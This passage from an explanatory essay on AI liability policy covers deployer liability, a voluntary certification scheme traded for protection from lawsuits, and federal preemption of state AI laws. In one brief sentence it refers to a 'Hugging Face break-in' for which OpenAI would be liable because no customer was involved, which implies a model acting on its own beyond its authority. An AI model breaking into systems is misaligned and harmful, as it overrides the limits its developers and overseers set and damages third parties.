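A statute also has to specify who pays when a business builds an agent on someone else's model. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) notes that this is especially hard with openly released models. Under the AI LEAD Act, a court could hold the business that deployed the model liable in the developer's place if the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach. An American company that used a foreign model would therefore take on some of the developer's risk, making such models less attractive unless the developer could be sued and could pay. The bill would also require foreign developers to appoint a representative in the United States to receive legal papers, though this would not help victims collect money held abroad.

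### Trading certification for protection

Ball proposes a voluntary scheme in which the government would authorise private bodies to set safety standards and check whether developers meet them. A developer that opted in and met a heightened standard of care would be protected from tort claims over its customers' misuse of its models. The standards could cover monitoring for illicit requests or research on keeping models under control. Several bodies could compete, and the government would supervise them to prevent a race to the bottom. A similar 2025 California bill, SB 813, would have shielded developers that complied with third-party standards, even ones not written into law, according to AI Frontiers.

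Ball's plan accounts for the regulator's lack of knowledge. A private body could probably hire engineers and revise its standards faster than a government agency, and competing bodies could try different approaches. But developers would choose their own certifiers, so Weil's worry about lenient certifiers also applies.

Deciding how much protection to offer is harder. In the earlier example of A and B, suppose certification requires only the known precaution and gives full protection from lawsuits. By joining the scheme, A would spend $3 million on the known precaution and pay no damages, instead of spending $3 million on the second precaution and expecting to pay $5 million in damages. Both developers join, A gives up the second precaution, and the total cost rises from $33 million to $36 million.

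If certification gives no protection, joining would raise each developer's costs by $500,000, because the known precaution costs more than it saves them in damages. Neither developer would join unless customers or investors rewarded them for joining.

Partial protection can work better than either. If certified developers expected to pay for 35 per cent of the harm they caused instead of 50 per cent, both would join and A would still take the second precaution. The total cost would fall to $29 million, the same as with a compulsory rule and liability together. But in this example the figure has to be between 30 and 40 per cent, because A would give up the second precaution below that range and would not join above it. Legislators would need to know the developers' costs to work out the range, so a voluntary scheme brings back some of the knowledge problem it was meant to avoid.

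Lawmakers could offer partial protection by telling courts to presume that a certified developer was careful, while letting victims prove otherwise. Or they could protect certified developers from punitive damages only. Ball limits the protection to misuse, so it doesn't cover what a model does on its own. Under that limit, OpenAI would still have been liable for the Hugging Face break-in, because no customer was involved.

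Protecting developers from misuse claims would remove much of their financial reason to invent better safeguards against criminals than their certifiers require. The loss may be small, since courts often excuse developers from paying for users' crimes anyway. For the same reason, developers might not value the protection much. Ball's offer would become more attractive to them if courts or legislatures started to hold developers responsible for misuse, so supporters of certification have some reason to want stronger liability first.

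Ball considered a broader exchange in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. Companies or a standards body would define best practices, and any developer that followed them would in effect be safe from lawsuits. A start-up with a better idea could ignore them and rely on its liability insurance. That leaves some room to discover better practices, but mostly for newcomers confident enough to give up the protection, since an established developer would do better financially by following the existing ones.

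### Should federal law replace state law?

When Congress passes its own rules, it has to decide how much state law to leave in place. A savings clause lists the state laws that survive a federal statute, but it does not always protect lawsuits. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a woman injured in a car without an airbag sued its manufacturer. Federal safety rules had deliberately let carmakers choose between airbags and other restraints. The Supreme Court held that her claim conflicted with those rules, even though the statute said that complying with federal standards did not exempt anyone from common-law liability. Similarly, if an agency let AI developers choose how to contain their models, a developer might argue that no state jury could find its choice careless.

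The AI LEAD Act would override state law only where the two conflict and would let states adopt stronger protections. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act would displace certain state AI rules but let states go further, and its savings clause may leave considerable room for general state law, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

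The Great American AI Act, a draft that Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte released in June, would for three years override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on their use, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would replace the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal duties to publish safety frameworks, and developers could owe up to $1 million a day for violations. Ordinary negligence law would probably survive because it applies to everyone, not specifically to AI. A state statute that made AI developers strictly liable would be more likely to be overridden, especially if it applied to harm from models in testing.

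Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar are negotiating a bill that would override state AI laws, give developers a duty of care to prevent catastrophes and let the government block unsafe models. They had published no text by mid-September, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), so the bill is hard to judge. If only the government could enforce the new duty and the bill eliminated state tort claims, victims could be worse off than they are now.

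Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill that would let the government act against a model only if it posed an imminent, catastrophic risk, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026). The draft would also override some state laws. After Politico published it in October, Anthropic said the wording was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). With such narrow powers, the government would have to leave most smaller risks to other laws, so it would matter a good deal whether the bill left state tort law in place.

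Supporters of preemption argue that developers build one product for the whole country and should not have to follow dozens of different laws. Kevin Frazier, who wrote the AI Frontiers article, adds that large labs have compliance teams but smaller companies may not. He also thinks it is too early to rely heavily on tort law, because judges without technical expertise could shape AI development in unintended ways.

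Weil replies that this argument works much better against prescriptive rules than against liability. States could require incompatible safety tests, but strict liability sets no procedures to comply with and gives a developer the same reason everywhere to make its models safer. The basic elements of negligence also vary little between states. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the Great American AI Act would turn the current minimum for state legislation into a federal maximum, and that states have often acted when Congress has stalled. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on many state AI laws with no federal safety regime to replace them, and the Senate removed it by a vote of 99 to 1.

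Weil has the better argument about compliance costs, but a state liability law may cover only a small share of the harm a developer causes. Rhode Island has about 0.3 per cent of the American population. If harm fell evenly across the country and only Rhode Island had strict liability, a precaution that prevented $10 million of expected harm nationwide would save a developer about $30,000 in damages under that law. A California law would have more influence, because the state has about 12 per cent of the population and several leading developers are based there. A federal strict liability rule would cover the whole country, and Weil accepts that there is a case for one.

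Trahan has now written both parts of such an arrangement, with minimum federal duties in the Great American AI Act and liability without fault in the CLAIM Act. Passing both would come close to the combination Shavell's model favours, as long as meeting the federal duties was not a defence to liability claims. Neither is close to becoming law. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the first draft of that act within hours of its release. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026) reports that many observers thought it unlikely to get out of committee.
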